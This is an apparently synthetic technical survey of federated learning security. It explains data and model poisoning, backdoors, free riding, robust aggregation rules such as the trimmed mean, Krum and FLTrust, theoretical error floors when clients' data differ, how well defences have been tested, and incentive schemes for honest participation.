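# Open problems in federated learning security: incentives, communication cost and personalisation

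## How federated learning works, how it is attacked and how it is defended

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate participants. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change to the model, called an update. A central server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends that back out to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind the messages people type and the photographs they take on their phones, which are often too private or too large to copy into a data centre. Google later used the method in its Gboard phone keyboard, Apple in its Siri voice assistant, and the Chinese bank WeBank in predicting credit risk.

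The same arrangement creates a security problem because the server never sees the records behind an update, so it cannot check a client's calculation by repeating it. A client with poor data, no data or hostile intent can return numbers that look much like everyone else's. Researchers have published dozens of defences, but each depends on conditions that a real deployment may not meet.

### One round of training

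Training proceeds in rounds, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides into five steps. First, the server picks some of the available clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Second, those clients download the current model. Third, each client trains the model on its local data. Fourth, the server collects and combines the clients' updates. Fifth, it applies the combined update to the shared model.

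The local step is ordinary gradient descent. A client takes a small batch of its examples, works out the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest), and moves the model's parameters a short way in the opposite direction. It repeats this for one or more passes over its data. If client *k* ends round *t* with parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$, the server computes

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

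where $n_k$ is the number of examples client *k* holds and *n* is the total over the clients in the round. This is federated averaging. Averaging the updates $w_{t+1}^{k}-w_t$ with the same weights and adding the result to the old model $w_t$ gives the same answer. A client with 600 examples counts three times as much as one with 200. The server usually has only the client's word for $n_k$, so a client that overstates its data gains influence without sending anything unusual.

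Clients take many local steps per round because communication limits training more than computation does. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less, and found that extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a single gradient step each time. Averaging separately trained neural networks does not obviously produce a good model, so they tested it on pairs of models that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. When the two models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging meets this second condition because every client in a round starts from the same shared model.

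Who the clients are makes a great difference to security. Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings, with these typical features:

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other small devices | Companies, hospitals, separate data centres |
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Share taking part in a round | A tiny fraction, 50 to 5,000 devices | Most or all |
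| Participation over time | Usually once per training task | Round after round |
| Identity | The server cannot call on a particular client | The server knows each client |
| Reliability | 5% or more drop out of a round | Relatively high |

Gboard's next-word prediction is a cross-device system. Training in such systems typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives MELLODDY as an example of the cross-silo setting. In that project, more than ten large pharmaceutical companies used federated learning for drug discovery. An attacker who controls one phone among hundreds of millions may never be selected for a training round, whereas one dishonest company among ten takes part in every round and can adjust its behaviour as it watches the model change.

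### Who may misbehave, and what harm follows

A malicious client may send the server anything. Researchers often call such clients "Byzantine", a term from the study of faults in distributed computer systems. Theorists usually assume that these clients know how the server combines updates, see what the honest clients send, and coordinate with each other. Some of this is realistic. The server sends the current model to every selected client, so an attacker who controls one client in the round can inspect the model's parameters. The attacker may have taken over genuine devices or registered fake ones. An attack that uses many fake identities under one controller is called a Sybil attack.

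Strategic clients depart from the protocol when they gain by it, but they have no wish to damage the model. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes selfish clients that steer the shared model towards their own data, which harms everyone whose data look different. Strategic clients will respond to rewards and penalties, whereas a saboteur may accept any penalty to carry out the attack.

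Clients also have reason to distrust the server, which can follow the protocol exactly and still study the updates it receives. McMahan and colleagues gave a simple example in their first paper on federated learning. If a model's input is a list of the words that occur in a text, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. This is harder with larger and denser models, but still possible. Some systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. An actively hostile server could alter the model itself, and no averaging rule would prevent that, because the server applies the rule.

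Clients can do several kinds of harm. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model fail on inputs of every kind. Cao and colleagues found that an attack designed for one well-known defence could succeed even with that defence in place. On a version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it raised the model's error rate from 10% to 90%, which is the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

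A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, and then gives the output the attacker wants. In an example from Avent and colleagues, a small visual mark causes an image classifier to label green cars as birds. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) ranks backdoors as much weaker than untargeted attacks because they affect only some inputs. That ranking is fair as a measure of breadth, but it doesn't measure how hard backdoors are to find. A model with a backdoor can get its usual score on an accuracy test that would reveal an untargeted attack. Avent and colleagues cite experiments in which an attacker with 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor despite anomaly detection at the server,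 and others in which poisoning a single round was enough.

An attacker can carry out either kind of poisoning with false data or false updates. False updates are at least as powerful, because a malicious client could directly send any update that a poisoned dataset would produce. False data may still be the more common threat, because tampering with what a device records takes less access than tampering with the software that trains on it.

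Free riding means taking the shared model, or a payment for helping to train it, without doing the work. Raj P V and colleagues describe some clients that return arbitrary numbers to save computing power, and others that train on a small dataset but claim a large one to collect a bigger reward. The model then learns from less data than expected from the number of clients, and the free riders benefit from the honest clients' work.

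### How the main defences work

Plain averaging gives no protection against malicious clients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can set any weighted average of the updates to any value it chooses. If the client knows what the others will send and its own weight is not zero, it can calculate the update that brings the average to its target. Changing the weights does not help unless the server already knows which client to give a weight of zero.

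Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for a single parameter, and a malicious fifth sends 10. The average is 2.8, although the honest clients agree on roughly 1.0. If the server drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, it gets (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3, or about 1.03. No value from the fifth client can move this result outside the range from 0.97 to 1.03.

This is the trimmed mean, and the server applies it to each parameter separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed it together with the median, which takes the middle value for each parameter (1.0 in the example). Both are robust aggregation rules, which combine updates in a way that limits the influence of a malicious minority. The server must see every client's value for every parameter to use either rule. The trimmed mean also requires a good estimate of how many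 clients are malicious. If two clients send 10 and the server trims only one value at each end, the result rises to about 3.3. The median doesn't require this estimate, but it does require a majority of clients to be honest.

The proofs require the stronger assumption that all honest machines draw their data from the same distribution. Under that assumption, Yin and colleagues showed that the error malicious machines cause grows in proportion to their share of all machines and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples each machine holds. No algorithm can improve on that rate for the best-behaved class of training problems. Federated learning usually breaks the assumption, because the data on one person's phone is not a random sample of everyone's data, and this formally limits what any such rule can guarantee.

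The trimmed mean defends against sabotage but deals poorly with free riding. A client that returns the model unchanged in effect sends an update of 0. With the same four honest values, the plain average is 0.8 and the trimmed mean is about 0.97. Trimming repairs most of the damage to the model, but the free rider still receives the model and any payment that goes with it.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, treats each update as a whole. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *n* is the number of clients and *f* is the maximum number that are malicious. It then adopts the update with the lowest total. If the server summed the distances to all the updates, several colluding clients could send extreme values to drag the centre of the group away, and the server would choose an accomplice's update at the new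 centre. In the example, *n* = 5 and *f* = 1, so the server counts two neighbours for each value. The two clients at 1.0 each score 0.01, those at 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the malicious client scores about 160, so Krum selects 1.0.

Krum's guarantee holds only if 2*f* + 2 < *n*, where *f* of the *n* clients are malicious, and honest updates are independent draws from one distribution. Those updates must also be precise. By the formula that Blanchard and colleagues derived, the true gradient must be at least 4.2 times as long as the typical error in an honest update when one of five clients is malicious, and about 36 times as long when 20 of 100 are. Gradients shrink as a model approaches its best performance, so the guarantee lapses towards the end of training, when small manipulations matter most. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) adds that whoever runs Krum must supply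 the number of malicious clients, and that Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of clients, while the median's grows only in proportion to it.

Norm clipping requires less of the server, which needs to know only that each update's norm, or overall length, is within a fixed bound. The server scales down any longer update before averaging. With a bound of 1.5, the malicious 10 in the example becomes 1.5 and the average is 1.1. If the client had sent −10, the clipped value would be −1.5 and the average 0.5, which is much worse, because clipping limits the size of an update but not its direction. The server must also assume that honest updates mostly fit within the bound and that there are too few malicious clients for their clipped updates to move the average far.

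Many systems add random noise after clipping, because the two steps together can provide differential privacy, a guarantee that any result of a computation would be almost equally likely whether or not any one client had taken part. This also limits how much a single client can corrupt the result. Avent and colleagues reported early success with this approach against backdoors, and later work in which attackers evaded it with rare kinds of input. The protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned contributions rises, and the noise reduces accuracy. Avent and colleagues also found no principled way to set the bound and the amount of noise for a given model and share of malicious clients.

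All the rules so far compare client updates with each other or with a fixed bound. FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, compares them with a reference update that the server computes itself. The server collects a small clean dataset for the task and trains on it in each round as a client would. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, with negative values set to zero so that updates pointing away from the reference are ignored. The server then rescales every update to the length of the reference, so that oversized updates gain no extra influence, and averages them using the trust scores as weights.

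FLTrust does not need an honest majority, so it can work in conditions where the median fails. In one experiment, 60% of the clients were malicious and colluded in an attack optimised against FLTrust. The model's error rate on MNIST was still 4%, the same as federated averaging without any attack, and the server's dataset held fewer than 100 examples. The server must see each individual update, and its own data must resemble the clients' combined data, although Cao and colleagues found that the method works well as long as the two do not diverge too far. Even a small dataset of this kind can be hard to build, because organisations often turn to federated learning when they cannot obtain representative data centrally, and a hundred examples cannot cover the habits of a million users. According to *GuardFed* (2025), newer defences that evaluate each client's update also typically rely on a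 clean dataset assembled by the server.

A server can also try to identify malicious clients and expel them. FLDetector, which Khan and colleagues chose as one of three representative defences, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and from recent changes in the shared model. It then gives each client a suspicion score based on how far the actual update is from the prediction. After several rounds, the server groups the clients by average score, removes the group with the highest scores and restarts training. This method needs every client's full update over consecutive rounds, and it assumes that only honest clients send predictable updates. Cross-silo systems can supply this history, but in cross-device systems most clients take part only once, so the server has no history for them.

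The evidence for these defences is weaker than you would expect from the number of papers. Khan and colleagues examined 50 of them from leading venues. About 30% relied on MNIST, a dataset so simple that models trained on it withstand many attacks without any defence. Around half gave all clients similar data, some 40% used only crude attacks such as random noise or flipped labels, and 24% tested the cross-device setting. Only 4% measured how the defence affected individual clients rather than the average. FLTrust was tested more thoroughly than most, on six datasets and against attacks tailored to the defence, though the 4% error rate quoted above comes from MNIST.

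In the same review, however, Khan and colleagues ran a strong untargeted attack on a cross-device task and found that it had no effect, even though the server used a plain average. The task involved 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, 50 of whom took part in each round. At that scale, a realistic attacker controls too few of the selected clients to ruin the model, so very large systems may need little protection from untargeted poisoning. The result does not extend to backdoors, which require far less influence, or to a consortium of ten companies.

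### What remains open

In 2019 Avent and colleagues ended their review of attacks and failures with a list of unsolved problems. Nobody had measured how much more an attacker gains by falsifying updates than by falsifying data, or how much an attack during training makes the finished model easier to fool. Training a model on deliberately misleading inputs, a common way to harden it, looked too demanding for phones. Developers lacked tools for finding faults in data they were not allowed to see. The other two problems were more fundamental. Robust aggregation rules tend to discard updates far from the median, including some from honest people with unusual data. Cryptography that hides individual clients from the server also prevents it from seeing which ones are malicious.

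The 2026 survey by Raj P V and colleagues covers several unsolved problems. They write that current methods typically struggle to tell malicious poisoning from ordinary differences between clients' data, and they propose causal analysis as a way forward. They also call for defences that adjust to circumstances, where today's rely on fixed thresholds, and for models that can isolate and repair damage without a full restart. Other needs they list are ways to verify a model's reasoning in safety-critical uses and methods for data other than images, which have been the focus of most research. They also recommend preparing for quantum computers, though this concerns future codebreaking more than dishonest clients. By their count, most research has described attacks and built defences to match, and less has addressed the reliability of aggregation or differences between clients.

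That last gap matters because differences between clients, or heterogeneity, undermine several defences at once. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 200 papers and concludes that heterogeneity makes attackers harder to detect and weakens both robust aggregation and differential privacy. Honest clients with unusual data, who appeared on the 2019 list mainly as a fairness concern, have turned out to be central to security as well.

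Much of the remaining difficulty in defending federated learning comes from three obstacles. First, clients may cheat for their own gain, and rules designed to stop sabotage do little to prevent this. Second, sending and checking updates uses bandwidth and computing time and reduces privacy, so the server often has to judge clients without seeing their full updates. Third, clients with different data may need different models, so the server has no single standard for telling a false update from an unusual one.

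## What robust aggregation can guarantee when honest clients differ

When honest clients' data differ, a malicious update and an honest but unusual one can look the same, and even the best aggregation rule loses some accuracy. The loss depends on the quality of the rule, the number of malicious clients and how much the honest ones differ.

### Two definitions

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a measure of a rule's quality. Suppose *n* clients send updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and at most *f* of the clients are malicious. The server does not know which, so the definition covers every group *S* of *n* − *f* clients that might be the honest ones. If $\bar{x}_S$ is the average update of such a group, a rule *F* is (*f*, κ)-robust when, for every *S*,

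$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2$$

The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates. The right side is κ times the variance of those updates, so a smaller κ means a better rule.

No rule can have a κ below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). With 20 clients, this minimum is 1/3 when four are malicious and 2 when eight are. The trimmed mean's κ is within a constant factor of the minimum when few clients are malicious. For Krum and the median, κ never falls below about 1, however few malicious clients there are, so these rules can miss the honest average by roughly the whole spread of the honest updates.

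To describe the clients, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, used a condition called (*G*, *B*)-gradient dissimilarity. Write $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the loss (the model's error) on client *i*'s data, *H* for the set of honest clients and $\mathcal{L}_H$ for their average loss. The condition requires that, for every setting θ of the model's parameters,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|^2$$

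*G* limits how much clients' gradients can disagree at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. *B* allows more disagreement when the model is far from that point. Earlier theory used *G* alone, which rules out even simple linear regression. For example, if a model has one parameter θ, and one client's gradient is θ while the other's is 0, their variance is θ²/4, which no fixed *G*² can bound. Both definitions are now standard. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) applies them to compressed updates, which add errors of their own.

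### Why some error remains however long training runs

Suppose that each client sends its full gradient and the server moves the model a distance of 1/*L* times the aggregate $R_t$, where *L* limits how quickly the gradient can change from one point to another. A standard inequality then gives

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{t+1})\le\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t)-\frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t)\|^2+\frac{1}{2L}\|R_t-\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t)\|^2$$

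The middle term is the progress an honest step would make, and the last term is the damage from errors in aggregation. By the two definitions, the squared error in $R_t$ is at most κ(*G*² + *B*²‖∇$\mathcal{L}_H$‖²). The loss is therefore certain to fall only while

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t)\|^2>\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

Below this level, the damage can cancel the progress. Over *T* rounds, the average squared gradient is at most this level plus a term proportional to 1/*T*. Longer training shrinks only the second term. When *B* is zero, the term that remains is κ*G*².

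Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that, in the worst case, every algorithm leaves an error on the order of the malicious share times *G*², however many gradients the clients compute. Allouah and colleagues extended this result to include *B*. In their proof, *f* clients have losses that are lowest at some point *z*, another *f* have losses that are lowest at 0, and a third group has losses that are also lowest at 0 but curve very gently. Either set of *f* clients could be the malicious one. The server receives the same messages in both cases, but the correct models differ, so whatever it returns is wrong in at least one case.

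### When the guarantee fails

With the smallest possible κ, the floor becomes

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

This grows without limit as the malicious share *f*/*n* approaches 1/(2 + *B*²). At or beyond that share, the proof can make the middle group's losses as flat as it needs and place *z* as far away as it likes without violating the limits set by *G* and *B*. No algorithm can then guarantee any level of accuracy. If *B* is zero, the limit is the familiar one half. These are the floors for 20 clients, up to constant factors:

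| Malicious clients | *B*² = 0 | *B*² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 *G*² | 0.17 *G*² |
| 4 | 0.33 *G*² | 1.00 *G*² |
| 5 | 0.50 *G*² | No guarantee |
| 8 | 2.00 *G*² | No guarantee |

Training may also slow down. With four malicious clients and *B*² = 2, the factor 1 − κ*B*² is 1/3, so under the bound, training may need three times as many rounds to remove the reducible part of the error. Researchers don't yet know whether a better method could avoid this slowdown.

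In practice *B* can be large. For convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, Allouah and colleagues showed that *B*² can be set to 2*r* − 1, where *r* is the sharpest curvature of any honest client's loss divided by a measure of the flattest curvature of the average loss. If *r* is 10, *B*² is 19 and the guarantee holds only when fewer than 1 in 21 clients are malicious.

An experiment on MNIST showed an early breakdown of this kind. Each of ten honest clients held images of a single digit, and between one and nine malicious clients joined them. All four robust rules in the test failed to converge once the malicious share passed a quarter, which is the limit the formula gives for *B*² = 2. The theory is less exact about the size of the error. In a regression test, when more than a quarter of clients were malicious, the predicted error was larger than the error before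 training, so the prediction was useless there. Allouah and colleagues also knew of no rule that attains the minimum κ exactly, so protection is proven only for malicious shares somewhat below 1/(2 + *B*²).

The floor disappears if *G* is zero, meaning one model can fit every honest client perfectly. Karimireddy and colleagues expect this of most realistic systems, because modern neural networks have so many parameters. Honest gradients then shrink together as training proceeds, so an attack stands out more. But *B* still limits the share of malicious clients that training can tolerate. And no single model, whatever its size, can satisfy two clients who want different outputs for the same input, so such clients may need separate models.

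### The cost to unusual honest clients

Suppose five honest clients send the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1 for one parameter. The plain mean is 0.6. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is 1.0, the same result as without the fifth client.

Any other (1, κ)-robust rule would do the same. The client that sent −1 might be malicious, so the definition must hold for the four clients that sent 1. Their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 1, ignoring the fifth client even if it is honest. If one of the four is the malicious client instead, the honest average is 0.5 and the honest variance is 0.75. The rule's squared error is then 0.25, a third of the variance. Even the best possible rule makes this error, because 1/3 is the minimum κ for five clients of whom one is malicious.

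Karimireddy and colleagues note that a client's "weird" update may be an attack or may carry specialised knowledge that no other client has, and the server cannot tell which. A rule that can disregard any *f* clients can also disregard *f* honest people with something in common, such as a rare disease or a minority language, so the choice of *f* determines how large a minority the model may ignore.

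Robust aggregation can also disadvantage larger groups. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others, with 20 clients holding different digits and no attackers. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, reached 82.6%. The researchers say that scores as low as these mean the model had learned only the two or three most common digits.

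They also devised the mimic attack, which exploits this tendency. Malicious clients all copy one honest client, which makes its data seem more typical than they are. Each copied update is genuine, so a filter has no false update to find. With 5 malicious clients among 25, accuracy fell to 37.3% under Krum and 64.3% under the median, while plain averaging, which has no defence, kept 92.7%.

### Partial remedies

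Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which divides the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Suppose half of a large population sends +1 and the other half sends −1. The true mean is 0, but the median is +1 or −1. If the server first pairs clients at random, about half the pairs average 0, so the median of the pair averages is also 0. With pairs, accuracy on the unbalanced digits rose to 95.6% for the median and 97.3% for the geometric median. Under the mimic attack, Krum still reached only 53.2%.

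However, one malicious client contaminates its whole group's average. If four of 20 clients (20%) are malicious, they can corrupt four of the ten averages (40%) after pairing. Bucketing also doesn't help the lone client in the example of five. That client is either paired with another, giving an average of 0, or left alone at −1. The other two groups average 1, so the median is still 1.

*Fixing by Mixing* introduced an alternative called nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. This lowers κ for Krum and the median to the order of the malicious share, which is the best possible. Allouah and colleagues tested it on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, and very different data on each client. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks.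 Without an attack, the model reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing improved every rule, but the best combination still lost 19 percentage points. Mixing also does not restore the excluded client's influence on the result. In the five-client example, it changes the updates to 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the trimmed mean is still 1.0.

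Centred clipping keeps every client's update but limits how far each one can pull the result away from the server's initial guess at the average. This method kept 98.8% accuracy on the unbalanced digits and 91.5% under the mimic attack. However, its proof holds only when at most 10% of clients are malicious, and the right limit on each client's pull depends on how much honest updates vary, which the server does not know.

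Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnCAgg* that existing defences discard honest updates when clients' data differ, and rely on fixed thresholds even though attackers can earn trust by behaving honestly in some rounds. Their method groups similar updates and uses outside information, in the form of at least two clients known to be honest, to identify the honest group. It then tries to reconnect scattered honest updates to that group. A hospital consortium might be able to vouch for two members, but a phone network would find it harder to vouch for any particular phone. Two trusted clients with ordinary data also cannot show that a third with unusual data is honest.

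### How well researchers have tested the defences

The experimental evidence is also weakest on heterogeneity. Khan and colleagues counted six common weaknesses in the 50 defence papers they examined, then reran defences to measure the effect of most of these weaknesses. They used MNIST, the similar but harder Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and FEMNIST (characters handwritten by 3,400 people).

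| Weakness | How common | What the re-tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% relied on MNIST | With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy under the trimmed mean fell by less than 1% on MNIST and by up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| Similar data on every client | About 50% | As clients' data diverged, accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST fell from 80% to 59% |
| Slow training methods | About 40% | An attack that had cut MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 slow rounds cut it from 98% to 96% in 50 rounds of federated averaging |
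| Small-scale settings | Only 24% tested cross-device training | Two of the three defences need client histories that cross-device systems lack |
| Crude attacks | About 40% | With very different data, a stronger attack cut the 59% above to 51% |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% gave results per client | An attack cut overall accuracy on FEMNIST from 82% to 66%, and most clients fell below 66% |

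Besides the trimmed mean, Khan and colleagues re-tested FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates differ from its predictions. When the attackers slightly altered their data, FLDetector caught all of them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST, where honest updates are more scattered and hide malicious ones. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack against FLDetector in which each malicious client works out what the server will predict for it and sends that prediction with a small harmful change. With federated averaging and 20% of clients malicious, FLDetector missed every attacker on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it missed two-thirds of the attackers and expelled 17% of the honest clients.

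The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after an attack. It uses stored updates to estimate what the honest clients would have sent, and only occasionally asks them to compute new ones. On MNIST it restored accuracy to 91%, against 92% before the attack, but on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 it fell short by 11 and 19 points. In one comparison FedRecover reached about 76%, while retraining with the same number of fresh updates reached about 80%. Storing the updates took around 200 GB even for MNIST.

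These failures are serious for a defence that claims to withstand 20% malicious clients. They matter less if attackers can never control so many.

### How serious poisoning is at production scale

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that attackers cannot control as many clients as attack papers commonly assume. Those papers set the malicious share at up to 25%, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limits at 0.1% of devices for an attacker who falsifies data and 0.01% for one who falsifies updates, because falsifying updates requires breaking into each phone and staying undetected. The theory is consistent with their view of such small shares, since at 0.1% the best possible floor is only about 0.001 *G*². The disagreement is therefore mainly about how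 many clients an attacker can control.

In one set of experiments, robust rules kept the loss of accuracy to 1 percentage point or less when the share of malicious clients was realistic. Norm clipping protected the model about as well as rules that need more computation. Krum performed poorly when clients' data differed, reaching 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 86.6% for plain averaging. Even plain averaging appeared to withstand attacks, mainly because most rounds included no attacker. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01% of the population is malicious, an attacker appears in about one round in 200.

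The evidence for plain averaging is weaker than the evidence for robust rules. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that falsified updates from 0.01% of FEMNIST clients cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, but elsewhere they put the loss from the same attack at about 2 points. They also score each run by its best accuracy in any round, so a model that trained well for 200 rounds and then collapsed would still score well. Under plain averaging, a single malicious update can cause such a collapse.

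Khan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, showed that plain averaging can tolerate only so many attackers even on the much larger Stack Overflow task, where an attack by 20% of clients, or about 60,000 users, did significant damage. The paper gives the threshold below which the attack has no effect as 5% of clients in one passage and 2% in another. The server's optimiser, Adam, rescales each step, which may also have limited the harm.

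Later work disputes the assumption that attacks are expensive and weak. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that operators keep out fake accounts. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates what happens if they do not, at a price of $1 per fake client. In a system with 3,400 honest clients and norm clipping, adding 850 fake clients cost $850, made up 20% of the population and reduced accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Adding another 608 increased the drop to 17 points. At the same price, reaching 20% of a system with a billion honest users would cost $250 million, excluding the cost of evading detection. Cheap fake clients are therefore a serious threat to small and medium-sized systems, but a much smaller threat to the largest.

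*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) argues that earlier attacks were weak because malicious clients coordinated within each round but could push the model in different directions from one round to the next, so much of their effect cancelled out. Its own attack, PoisonedFL, keeps the direction consistent across rounds and adjusts the strength over time. The attack in the Stack Overflow test recalculates its direction from the honest updates, so it may have the same weakness as the earlier attacks. That test found no damage, but this doesn't rule out damage from an attack with a consistent direction.

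For small groups of organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued instead that falsified updates are impractical because an outsider would have to break into a professionally run bank or hospital and maintain access, while an insider would risk breach of contract or criminal liability. But in a consortium of ten, one dishonest member is already 10% of the clients, above the limit of 1 in 21 in the earlier example. A member can falsify its own updates without breaking in, so the group's safety depends largely on whether its members have a reason to cheat.

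## Why clients take part, hold back effort or cheat

Training uses a client's computing time, electricity and bandwidth. Its updates may reveal something about its data, which it may have paid a lot to collect. Among competing companies, a good update also improves a competitor's model. In return, the client gets a better model, a payment or both. As Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025) point out in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, each client bears its own burden, while the benefits are often late, uncertain and shared by everyone. They expect real clients to follow the protocol only when it suits them. For example, a hospital with excellent records could reasonably object to improving the model for hospitals with poor ones.

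### Why free riding can pay

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) analysed this problem in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*. In their model, a client that contributes *m* data points at a cost of *c* each, and receives a model with accuracy *a*, has a payoff of *a* − *cm*. Accuracy rises with the amount of data, but by less and less. One formula they use is

$$a(m)=a_{\text{opt}}-2\sqrt{k/m}$$

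where $a_{\text{opt}}$ is the best achievable accuracy and *k* measures the difficulty of the task.

Suppose $a_{\text{opt}}$ is 95%, *k* is 1, and each data point costs a client the equivalent of 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A client working alone stops at 100 data points, where one more would add only as much accuracy as it costs. Its model is 75% accurate and its payoff is 65. If ten such clients pool 100 data points each, they all get a model that is 88.7% accurate. A client that withdraws its data still gets 88.3% and avoids a cost of 10. Every client has the same incentive to withdraw data until the whole group is down to 100 data points.

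Karimireddy and colleagues proved in general that when everyone receives the same model, only the client with the lowest cost contributes data, and only as much as it would have collected alone. If the task is too expensive for any single client, nobody contributes, although sharing such costs is a main reason to collaborate. The proof treats all data points as interchangeable, but a client with unusual data has more reason to contribute, because the model can't learn about its cases from anyone else's records.

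### How free riders avoid notice

A free rider still has to send the server an update. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* by Lin, Du and Liu (2019) was the first study of the problem. They considered clients that free ride because they lack suitable data, want to keep their data private or want to save computing power. In their tests on MNIST, one free rider was among 100 clients. When it sent very small random numbers, a common type of anomaly detector rated it the most normal client. A detector designed for data with many dimensions caught it, even when most clients held images of only one digit.

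Free riders could disguise themselves better by subtracting one of the last two shared models from the other and submitting the difference. This difference is the average of everyone's updates from the previous round, multiplied by the server's step size, so it looks like the result of real training. The second detector failed to catch it when the step size was small. Lin and colleagues then added a check on how widely the values within each update vary. They assumed that free riders cheat in every round and never collude, and that the server keeps no history.

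Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) proved in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* that training can still converge to the honest clients' model when free riders return the shared model unchanged or disguise it with random noise. The operator may therefore see nothing wrong with the finished model, even though some clients received it without contributing. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe some later audits that compare each client's past updates with the model's improvement and reduce the weight of those that add little. The title of *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) indicates that detecting free riders in cross-silo systems was still a research topic that year.

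### When honesty pays

Detection need not be perfect if cheats lose enough when the server catches them. A simple illustration, which does not come from any of these studies, shows how much is enough. A client receives a payment *p* for a round, spends *c* on honest training and has put down a deposit *D*. If the server flags it as a cheat, it loses both the payment and the deposit. The server flags a real cheat with probability *q* and wrongly flags an honest client with probability *r*. An honest client expects to earn *p* − *r*(*p* + *D*) − *c*, and a cheat expects *p* − *q*(*p* + *D*). Honesty pays at least as well when

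$$(q-r)(p+D)\ge c$$

With *p* = 5, *D* = 5, *c* = 2 and *r* = 0.1, the server must catch at least 30% of cheats. At exactly 30%, honest clients and cheats both expect to earn 2.

A larger deposit makes up for weaker detection, but only to a point. With a deposit of 25, the server needs to catch only about 17% of cheats to deter cheating. But an honest client loses 30 each time the server wrongly flags it, so its expected earnings fall to zero, and any larger deposit would drive it away. At this level of payment, if the server catches fewer than about 17% of cheats, no deposit can both deter cheating and keep honest clients.

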